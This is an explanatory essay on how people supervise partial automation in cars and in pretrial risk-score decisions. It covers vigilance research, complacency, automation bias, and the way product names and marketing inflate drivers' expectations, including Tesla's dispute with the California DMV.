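# Human supervision of overpromised automation: evidence from driving and criminal justice

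## What are people asked to do when automation is partial?

In partial automation, a machine does part of a task and a person remains responsible for the whole. Many new cars can steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, and judges in much of the United States have a statistical risk score on file when they decide whether to jail someone before trial. In both settings, the designers rely on a person to compensate for the machine's limits by watching it, catching its errors, and taking over or overruling it. This work can be called human compensation.

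Volvo's Pilot Assist combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with lane centring, which steers the car between the lane markings. Volvo Cars' manual page, *Pilot Assist conditions and limitations*, tells the driver to keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road and to assess the system's performance continuously. It also describes a limit that would be hard to guess while driving. Below 70 km/h, Pilot Assist brakes to a halt behind a stopped vehicle it detects ahead. Above 70 km/h, it tries to hold the set speed and the driver must brake, unless the system was already following that vehicle when it stopped. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres a second, so a driver who first sees a stationary queue from 150 metres away has roughly five seconds before reaching it.

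In criminal justice, a judge at a first appearance hearing decides whether someone the police have just arrested will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge can release the person on a signed promise to return, demand a cash deposit, or add conditions such as monitoring. The judge has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes add facts about the person's job, family or record. In some cases the judge also has a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, with a recommendation that the judge may accept, modify or ignore. Observers in four Illinois counties found that bond hearings lasted only four to six minutes before the state's 2023 reform, according to *Some Observations Pretrial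 Hearings Before and After the PFA*. In Utah there is no hearing for the first decision. The judge logs into an online system, reads the file and enters a decision, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

For either arrangement to work, the person must know where the machine fails, keep attending to it, notice when it has gone wrong in the case at hand, and act before the harm is done. The driver gets fairly full instructions on all four, though they are in a manual, and the judge gets less. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes the PSA's scoring rules, tells judges in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) that the tool does not replace their discretion and that they should weigh it along with other information. The Utah printout, as Imai and colleagues describe it, shows the scores, the inputs, the events in the person's criminal history that produced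 those inputs, and the recommendation. Their description does not include an error rate. A judge can therefore catch a wrong input, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else, but has little information for deciding whether a correctly computed score is misleading about this particular defendant.

### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators use a six-level scale to sort a car's automation features by who does which part of the driving. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International.

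| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
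| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, with no limits on where it works |

Pilot Assist fits Level 2 when both functions are running. Mueller writes in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that most carmakers now offer something similar, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Level 3 is much rarer. Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell it to American consumers, in the 2024 model year.

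The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for how people compensate for the automation's limits, because responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system at Level 3. A Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, and the driver has to detect and respond to the rest. The driver must also supervise the system, decide when it is appropriate to use it, and take over the entire driving task immediately whenever necessary. Under the standard, a Level 2 driver cannot count on any notice before a takeover. If the system fails to recognise a stopped lorry, it will not warn the driver of that failure, so the driver has to find the problem by looking.

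At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its design conditions. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it, but has the weaker duty of staying "receptive". SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear and react to without monitoring it. When a Level 3 system nears its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. The person must also react to obvious mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. A Level 3 user can look away from the road without neglecting these duties, but a Level 2 driver who looks away for long is no longer supervising. The two levels can feel much alike from the driver's seat because the car steers itself in both.

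According to SAE International, a level expresses what the designers intend the human to do. Manufacturers assign the levels, and no test can measure them. They are easy to misread as grades of quality. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person who must take over, and a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. A Level 2 system can therefore become far more capable without relieving its driver of any duties. The better it drives, the less often the driver has to correct it, and people are poor at watching for rare faults.

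### Operational design domain

Every driving system below Level 5 is designed to work only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and light. These conditions are called its operational design domain. One system's domain might be motorways in fair weather with clear lane markings, and another's might be a few streets around a port in daylight.

Levels 2 and 3 also differ in who enforces the domain. A Level 3 or 4 system must detect when it is about to leave its domain and refuse to operate outside it. The standard doesn't require this at Level 2, so the driver may have to know the boundary and respect it. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings*, for example, says that the lane-keeping feature Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways and that drivers should not use it in construction zones or where cyclists or pedestrians may be present. Some of these boundaries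 are invisible or shift during a trip. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with adaptive cruise control. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that in 145 of the 467 crashes the agency examined, the car left the road in low-traction conditions such as rain. The agency noted that using Autopilot in such conditions fell outside Tesla's own recommendations.

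### How a risk assessment instrument works

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions used one before trial by 2019, according to a survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

The PSA is among the most open of them. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that its developers started with about 1.5 million cases and 960 candidate risk factors, and kept the 746,525 cases in which the court had released the defendant at some point before trial. They chose nine factors: age, a violent current charge, another pending charge, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates,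 and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each factor is worth a few whole points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, traces the points to a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to integers.

Anyone can calculate the tool's scores by hand. Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. She has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date last year. For failure to appear, she gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For new criminal arrest, she gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. If she were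 23 with the same record, that score would be 4. For new violent arrest, she gets 2 points, and the tool raises its "violence flag" only at 4. The scoring tables don't cover why she missed court, so if she was in hospital that day, only a person can take that into account.

Each jurisdiction then uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call. The scores mean the same thing everywhere, but the recommendation depends on how much risk the jurisdiction has chosen to tolerate. A judge who departs from the recommendation is said to override it.

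COMPAS, the other well-known American instrument, is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Outsiders cannot calculate its scores by hand. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), cites researchers who complain that the company refuses to share the factors, weights and detailed validations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the instrument suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. The secrecy therefore probably does not hide much sophistication, but it does stop a judge from checking how a given fact affected the score.

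### How accurate the scores are

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure here. If fewer than 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95 per cent of the time but useless. Researchers mostly report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who went on to fail (by missing court, say) than to a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

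Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, and found predictive validity values from 0.64 to 0.73. A separate review of sentencing tools found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Severson and Ferguson later tested the PSA on 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. They found values from 0.58 to 0.69, and the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.

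These tools provide some information, but not much, and the field's labels for them are generous. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* calls an AUC of 0.64 or more "good" and 0.71 or more "excellent", yet an "excellent" tool can still rank more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly. AUC also measures only ranking, not how often people with a given score actually fail. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article from the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), reports that between 89 and 91 per cent of the people marked by the PSA's violence flag were not rearrested for a violent charge within six months of release. A judge who reads the flag as a forecast of violence will therefore be wrong about nine times in ten. The flag may still pick out a group with a higher rate than usual, because violent rearrest is rare in general (about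 6 per cent of the Dane County cases led to one within a year).

Even a well-validated score has two further limits. Researchers can only observe how released defendants behave, so the evidence doesn't cover those whom judges kept in jail. The score also estimates what will happen if the court does nothing. As Imai and colleagues point out in their Utah paper, it doesn't estimate whether cash bail would change the outcome for a particular defendant, which is closer to what the judge needs to know.

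### Two kinds of supervision

The driver monitors the machine continuously. It acts all the time, its actions take effect unless the driver stops them, and the driver has seconds to intervene. The judge reviews cases one at a time, which is often called human oversight. The machine produces one output per case, nothing happens until the judge decides, and the judge has minutes to do so. A driver who stops paying attention therefore approves, in effect, whatever the car does next. An inattentive judge still has to make a decision, although signing off every recommendation unread would come close to doing nothing.

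Drivers and judges also differ in how easily they can see an error. A driver can see the car drifting out of its lane and finds out at once whether the correction worked. A risk score of 5 for someone who would have come back to court looks the same as a correct 5. The judge may learn months later that a released defendant was rearrested, but will never learn that a jailed one would have caused no trouble. So a judge may have more time than a driver but be less able to tell when to intervene.

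### When automation is overpromised

Automation is overpromised when its users are led to expect it to do more than it does. A lane-centring system that fails on faded markings is limited, but it is not overpromised if its drivers know this and watch for it.

NHTSA used almost the same idea when it closed its Autopilot investigation, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It linked the gap to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Such expectations can come from a system's design as well as from advertising. NHTSA's engineers found that drivers were encouraged to trust Autopilot by how much of the driving it did and how easily it engaged, while its checks on their attention were weak. A system's name and its instructions can also give drivers conflicting impressions. Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, a page of the owner's manual,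 groups features under the name "Self-Driving" and then states that none of them replaces the driver, who is responsible for learning their limitations. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving", among others, because people use it for everything from a car with no driver to one that performs any part of the driving.

The definition also applies in the courtroom, where the promise is usually less explicit. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 is overpromised to a judge who has only the printout and takes the label "violence flag" literally, but not to a judge who knows what that AUC means.

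## Why is supervising a mostly reliable machine hard?

A driver or judge who knows a machine's limits still has to notice when it has reached one, and then respond. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes both tasks harder, and that the human contribution becomes more crucial as the machine becomes more advanced. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators had begun to watch automatic controllers do work that had once been manual. Most of the laboratory evidence on her argument, some of it older than her paper, comes from people watching simulated instruments.

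### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate a process partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable. But they can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge says may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody designed for a person. These usually include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't. Because designers automate the easy parts, the remaining work is harder on average than the original job. Bainbridge calls this an irony because it is directly opposite to what one would expect.

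Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a process with few movements, and the output settles at its new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have only been watching may perform like novices, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also often happen when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. The first supervisors of automated plants could draw on their experience of running them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

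Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden failure has no such time and must act on very little information. Engineers describe this person as "out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle of acting, seeing the effect and adjusting. A driver who has about five seconds before reaching stopped traffic is in a worse position than most of Bainbridge's operators.

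Owners install a machine because it does the job better than a person, yet a person has to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

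Her argument fits driving better in some ways and the courtroom better in others. A driver may lose practice at steering on the roads where the car does it, while a judge still decides cases and so is less likely to lose that skill. But the judge has a harder time checking the machine, because experience doesn't show whether the PSA weighs its risk factors correctly.

### Out-of-the-loop performance

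Bainbridge presented few data of her own to support her argument. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute by Strauch that reuses her title, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that supports part of her argument. In the experiment, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, considers the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved.

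Other experiments have examined what happens after automation fails. In one, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) handled a navigation task. When it failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around them. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Similarly, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that its 30 participants recovered less well from a breakdown when the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

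Automating a task for a short time may do little harm to a person's manual performance afterward. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had people perform three simulated cockpit tasks at once: keeping a target centred, watching four meters and managing fuel. One task switched from manual to automatic control for ten minutes and then back. Performance after the return to manual control was not significantly worse than before. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and ten minutes is too short for a skill to decay. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every handover impairs performance.

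### The vigilance decrement

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research for her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a mostly uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* traces this research to British airborne radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more submarines the longer they watched, even though they were trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

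Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the Clock Test that Mackworth built. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some participants did this for two hours. Detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more gradually. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

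A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging the participant to try harder, also improved it sharply. The call may have helped more as an interruption than as encouragement, because detection did not improve when Mackworth told some participants to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone. If drivers are similar, telling them in a manual to stay attentive offers little protection.

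Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates two possible causes. Suppose that each moment of watching gives the observer some amount of evidence that a fault is present. The evidence is usually weaker when there is no fault and stronger when there is one, but the two ranges overlap, and the observer reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

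d′ = (average with a fault − average without a fault) / standard deviation

If d′ falls, the observer has become worse at telling faults from normal running. If the threshold rises, the observer can still tell them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting a fault, so correct detections and false alarms both fall. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, describes early experiments that supported each explanation. It also discusses a simpler explanation, that the observer sometimes stops attending to the display at all.

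The threshold explanation matters for supervision because a higher threshold can be a reasonable response to rare faults. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun that the review describes, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of displays with a larger disc varied from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger discs were common, people detected a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. Likewise, a supervisor who has learned that a machine hardly ever fails will need stronger evidence to believe that it is failing now.

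Driving is less dull than watching a pointer on a blank dial, and the decline in detection over time varies with the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. Louder, brighter or longer-lasting signals are easier to keep detecting, and people generally do better with sounds than with sights. Shalev also mentions people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and stroke survivors as groups who find sustained attention especially hard.

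Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" is too strong. In three classic sets of results that the 2025 review plots, observers detected between about 67 and 85 per cent of signals at the start and still detected between about 50 and 75 per cent at the end. That decline is serious for anyone relying on them to catch a dangerous fault. In a more realistic task, a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, people watching for hazards that the automation might miss also detected fewer as time passed. Only measurements on the road can show how much attention drivers lose in real cars.

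### Complacency

In Mackworth's test, the participant alone looked for the skips, but in supervising automation, the machine handles most faults and the person has to catch the rest. Automation complacency means checking such a machine less than its actual error rate warrants, typically after it has worked well for a long time.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 24 adults. The participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the meters and corrected faults. Over four sessions, they completed twelve ten-minute blocks with 16 faults in each. For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 faults in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the manual tasks, but warned them that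 the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

People whose computer alternated in reliability soon detected more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. The group whose computer had constant reliability kept detecting few. They improved when the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but did not reach the other group's level. Initial ability didn't explain the difference, since the two groups had performed about equally well when they watched the meters without automation.

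In this experiment, the people with constant automation missed more faults and did no measurably better at tracking or fuel management. The lack of improvement on the other tasks matters because missed faults alone don't prove complacency. Someone who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails may just be using their attention sensibly. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between people whose constant computer caught 14 faults and those whose computer caught 9. There were only about six people at each level, but the result suggests that consistent automation can make people complacent even when it isn't very good. A car that handles the same commute the same way every morning is much like the constant condition.

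Complacency also seems to depend on having something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This limits where the complacency finding applies, but it may offer little reassurance about driving, where a phone can easily become the other task.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to follow a target, watch gauges and respond to points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times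 and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although correct instruments were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

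The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are. The score counts every event equally, but in driving, missing one lorry can matter more than years of good lane keeping.

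Complacency concerns how someone directs attention, while automation bias shows in what the person does or fails to do. A driver who looks at a phone because the car has steered well for months is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong that day. A judge who reads the whole file, sees that one of the listed convictions belongs to somebody else, and still defers to the algorithm's score shows automation bias without complacency. The concepts overlap in errors of omission, since a person who has stopped checking will also miss whatever the machine doesn't announce. The two may need different remedies, because persuading people to look more often won't help if they see the contrary evidence and discount it.

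Skitka also tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students during training that they must verify the aid's instructions. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

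### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would give better results than one's own judgement. Bainbridge described similar behaviour long before the term existed. She knew of a plant where operators working at night would run the process by hand unless managers were there. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, operators left assignments to the computer when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy. None of these cases proves aversion. The night-shift operators may have distrusted the controller or wanted to use their skills.

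Frequent false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation, and even an accurate alarm can produce many of them. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of real faults and 1 per cent of checks with no fault. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults. The alarm sounds for 99 of them, but also for 999 checks with no fault, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false. An operator might understandably start to ignore the alarm, but would then ignore the 99 real faults as well. The PSA's violence flag has the same problem, since most of the people it marks are not rearrested for violence.

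People can underrate a machine and still follow it when it is wrong. Skitka's students thought that the aid announced events correctly about 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In court, a judge who overrides a risk score may be rejecting good advice or correcting a bad score, and counting overrides is not enough to tell which.

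### The arithmetic of joint failure

If people check less carefully as a machine improves, some of the improvement disappears. The figures below are purely illustrative.

| System | Critical errors per 100,000 hours | Share the supervisor misses | Errors that go uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Improved | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Improved, with a less attentive supervisor | 10 | 50% | 5 |

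The number of uncaught errors is the number of machine errors multiplied by the share the supervisor misses. In the second row, the machine makes a tenth as many errors, but uncaught errors fall by only a fifth. In the third row, they don't fall at all. In general, reducing a machine's errors by some factor doesn't reduce uncaught errors if the supervisor's miss rate rises by the same factor.

A sufficiently reliable machine still leaves fewer errors uncaught, because uncaught errors can never outnumber the errors it makes. A system with three critical errors per 100,000 hours would do better with nobody watching than the original system did with an attentive supervisor. The benefit also depends on how many errors the original supervisor caught. If that supervisor had missed 20 per cent, 20 errors would have gone uncaught, compared with at most 10 for the improved system. A tenfold improvement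 can fail to reduce uncaught errors only if the original supervisor was catching at least 90 per cent.

The example assumes that both systems run for the same number of hours, that all errors are equally serious, and that a caught error does no harm. It also assumes that the supervisor never causes an accident by correcting a machine that was right. The errors that remain after an improvement could well be the harder ones to catch. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

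The most important assumption is that the miss rate rises as the machine gets better. Vigilance research supports this, since people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, but Parasuraman and colleagues' comparison of computers that caught 9 and 14 faults out of 16 does not support it. We can't tell from either how steep the rise would be for a very reliable machine, because laboratory participants meet several faults in an hour or less. The improved system in the example makes one critical error every 10,000 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work.

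Counting only the errors supervisors miss can also hide what they contribute. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating human variability mainly as a source of error. They argue that technical systems mostly work because people adapt to gaps the designers did not foresee. In one of their examples, operating-room staff had to relabel channels, reset sensors and rearrange the screen of a new patient monitor before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Work like this prevents errors that would otherwise be attributed to the machine. If supervisors of other systems do similar work, those systems' error rates would rise without them.

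## How do names and marketing shape what people expect?

The share of errors a supervisor misses depends partly on what that person believed about the machine before using it. A driver who thinks the car will stop for stationary traffic has less reason to look for it. The same driver may also use the system outside the conditions it was designed for, where it makes more errors. These effects multiply, so if overconfidence doubles both the number of errors a driver meets and the share the driver misses, four times as many go uncaught with the same machine.

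*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a German driving simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler. Some participants read an introduction that promoted trust in a Level 3 system, and others read one that lowered it. The more trusting group spent longer looking at another task and was less likely to step in when it was unclear whether the automation was driving safely. When they had to take over urgently, they reacted more slowly and were more likely to crash.

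Liza Dixon, a researcher on human-machine interaction, coined the term "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing". *Autonowashing* (2020) defines it as making unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. Under this definition, a carmaker can praise how smoothly its system steers, but it is autonowashing if it implies that the driver may stop watching.

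### What a name suggests

The best-known evidence on names is a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers which activities would be safe while a system was running. Each driver heard the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five then on sale: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. The interviewers did not mention the manufacturers or describe what the systems did.

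According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 per cent for any other system name. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others. People were most likely to consider each activity in the survey safe with Autopilot, while responses to the other four names differed less from one another.

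Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people asked about Autopilot were more trusting to begin with. But many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's system, so their answers may reflect Autopilot's reputation as well as its name. The answers also didn't match how the products worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, because it checks their attention with a camera. Yet respondents were more likely to think that driving hands-free was safe with Autopilot.

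*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, found that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The sample was 1,003 adult drivers, according to *AASHTO Journal*. The survey had no comparison group that heard plainer names, so it cannot show how much of this misunderstanding the names caused.

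Even regular users can expect too much of these systems. In a survey that IIHS published in 2022, Mueller and colleagues questioned about 600 regular users of three of them. They found that 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The name can't be the whole explanation, since Super Cruise users were the most confident. Whether a system allows hands-free driving may matter more, and so may the kind of person who buys each car.

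These surveys are several years old, and few of Teoh's respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. More recent polling does not show whether familiarity has weakened the effect of names. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) asked people to rate their understanding of the levels of automation after showing them a video that explained them, so their answers don't show what a buyer would infer from a name alone.

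### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness ran an on-road experiment for the same foundation. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and had them all drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the branding removed. Half learned about the system as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do. Both sets of materials contained the same essential safety information and nothing false, but their tone differed a good deal. The AutonoDrive brochure showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of its video hurried through the limitations in a flat voice.

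All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over, but their expectations of the car differed. Before the drive, Singer and Jenness asked whether the system would handle 18 driving situations and avoid a collision in eight others, with no help from the driver. The AutonoDrive group was more confident in the system in all 26, and the difference was statistically significant in 15, including all eight collision scenarios. In most of those eight, the real system would probably not have done enough to prevent the crash.

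Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher beside them.

| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 44% | 84% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel after an unexpected handover | 23% | 6% |
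| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

The handover figures are the weakest evidence in the table. Branding had no statistically significant effect on whether drivers responded within the four-second cutoff, and some drivers may have been waiting for instructions from the researcher. The study also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so doing so indicates confidence rather than misuse. However, the AutonoDrive group said they were more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while the system was on.

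Driving the car did not correct these expectations. After the drive, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision scenarios, mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of that group who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27 to 62 per cent. Nothing on the route exposed the mistake, and a pleasant half-hour drive seems to have raised people's opinion of the system in general.

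Two earlier studies by Beggiato and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness summarise, suggest when experience does help. In one, 51 people each read an accurate, overstated or understated description of adaptive cruise control and then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least. In the other, 15 people drove the same real route ten times and tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered. Exaggerated advertising may therefore lose a manufacturer its customers' trust when the faults are common. If the faults are rare, which is when supervision is hardest, customers may go on believing the advertising for years.

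The AutonoDrive experiment changed the name, wording, pictures and tone together, so nobody can say how much the name contributed. It is better evidence about marketing as a whole, including the test drive. Participants who first watched a researcher demonstrate the system in traffic kept their feet away from the pedals for longer than those who read a guide or watched a video, and were the least likely to respond to the handover within four seconds. Car buyers may get worse information than anyone in the experiment did. When researchers posed as customers at dealerships for six brands around Boston, many salespeople gave inadequate or wrong descriptions of safety-critical features.

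### Tesla and the California DMV

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began examining in 2021 whether Tesla's advertising broke the law. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* says the DMV filed two formal accusations in July 2022, but the DMV's own account dates them to November 2023. The case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a line on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed an attentive driver throughout.

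Tesla asked an administrative judge to dismiss the case, and the judge refused in June 2024 without deciding whether the claims were true, as Claims Journal reported in *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). At a five-day hearing in July 2025, Tesla also argued that the Constitution protected its advertising as speech and entitled it to a jury, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025).

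The judge issued a proposed decision that November, after considering the advertising and surveys of people who had seen it. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, from a trade site openly critical of Tesla's marketing, quotes the reasoning. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false". The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than unambiguously false, but also found that Tesla had exploited the ambiguity and that a reasonable person could take the name to mean that constant attention was unnecessary. Tesla had long maintained that "Autopilot" evokes aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. It also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that the line about trips with no action required described a future intention, though the judge noted that Tesla had written that line in the present tense.

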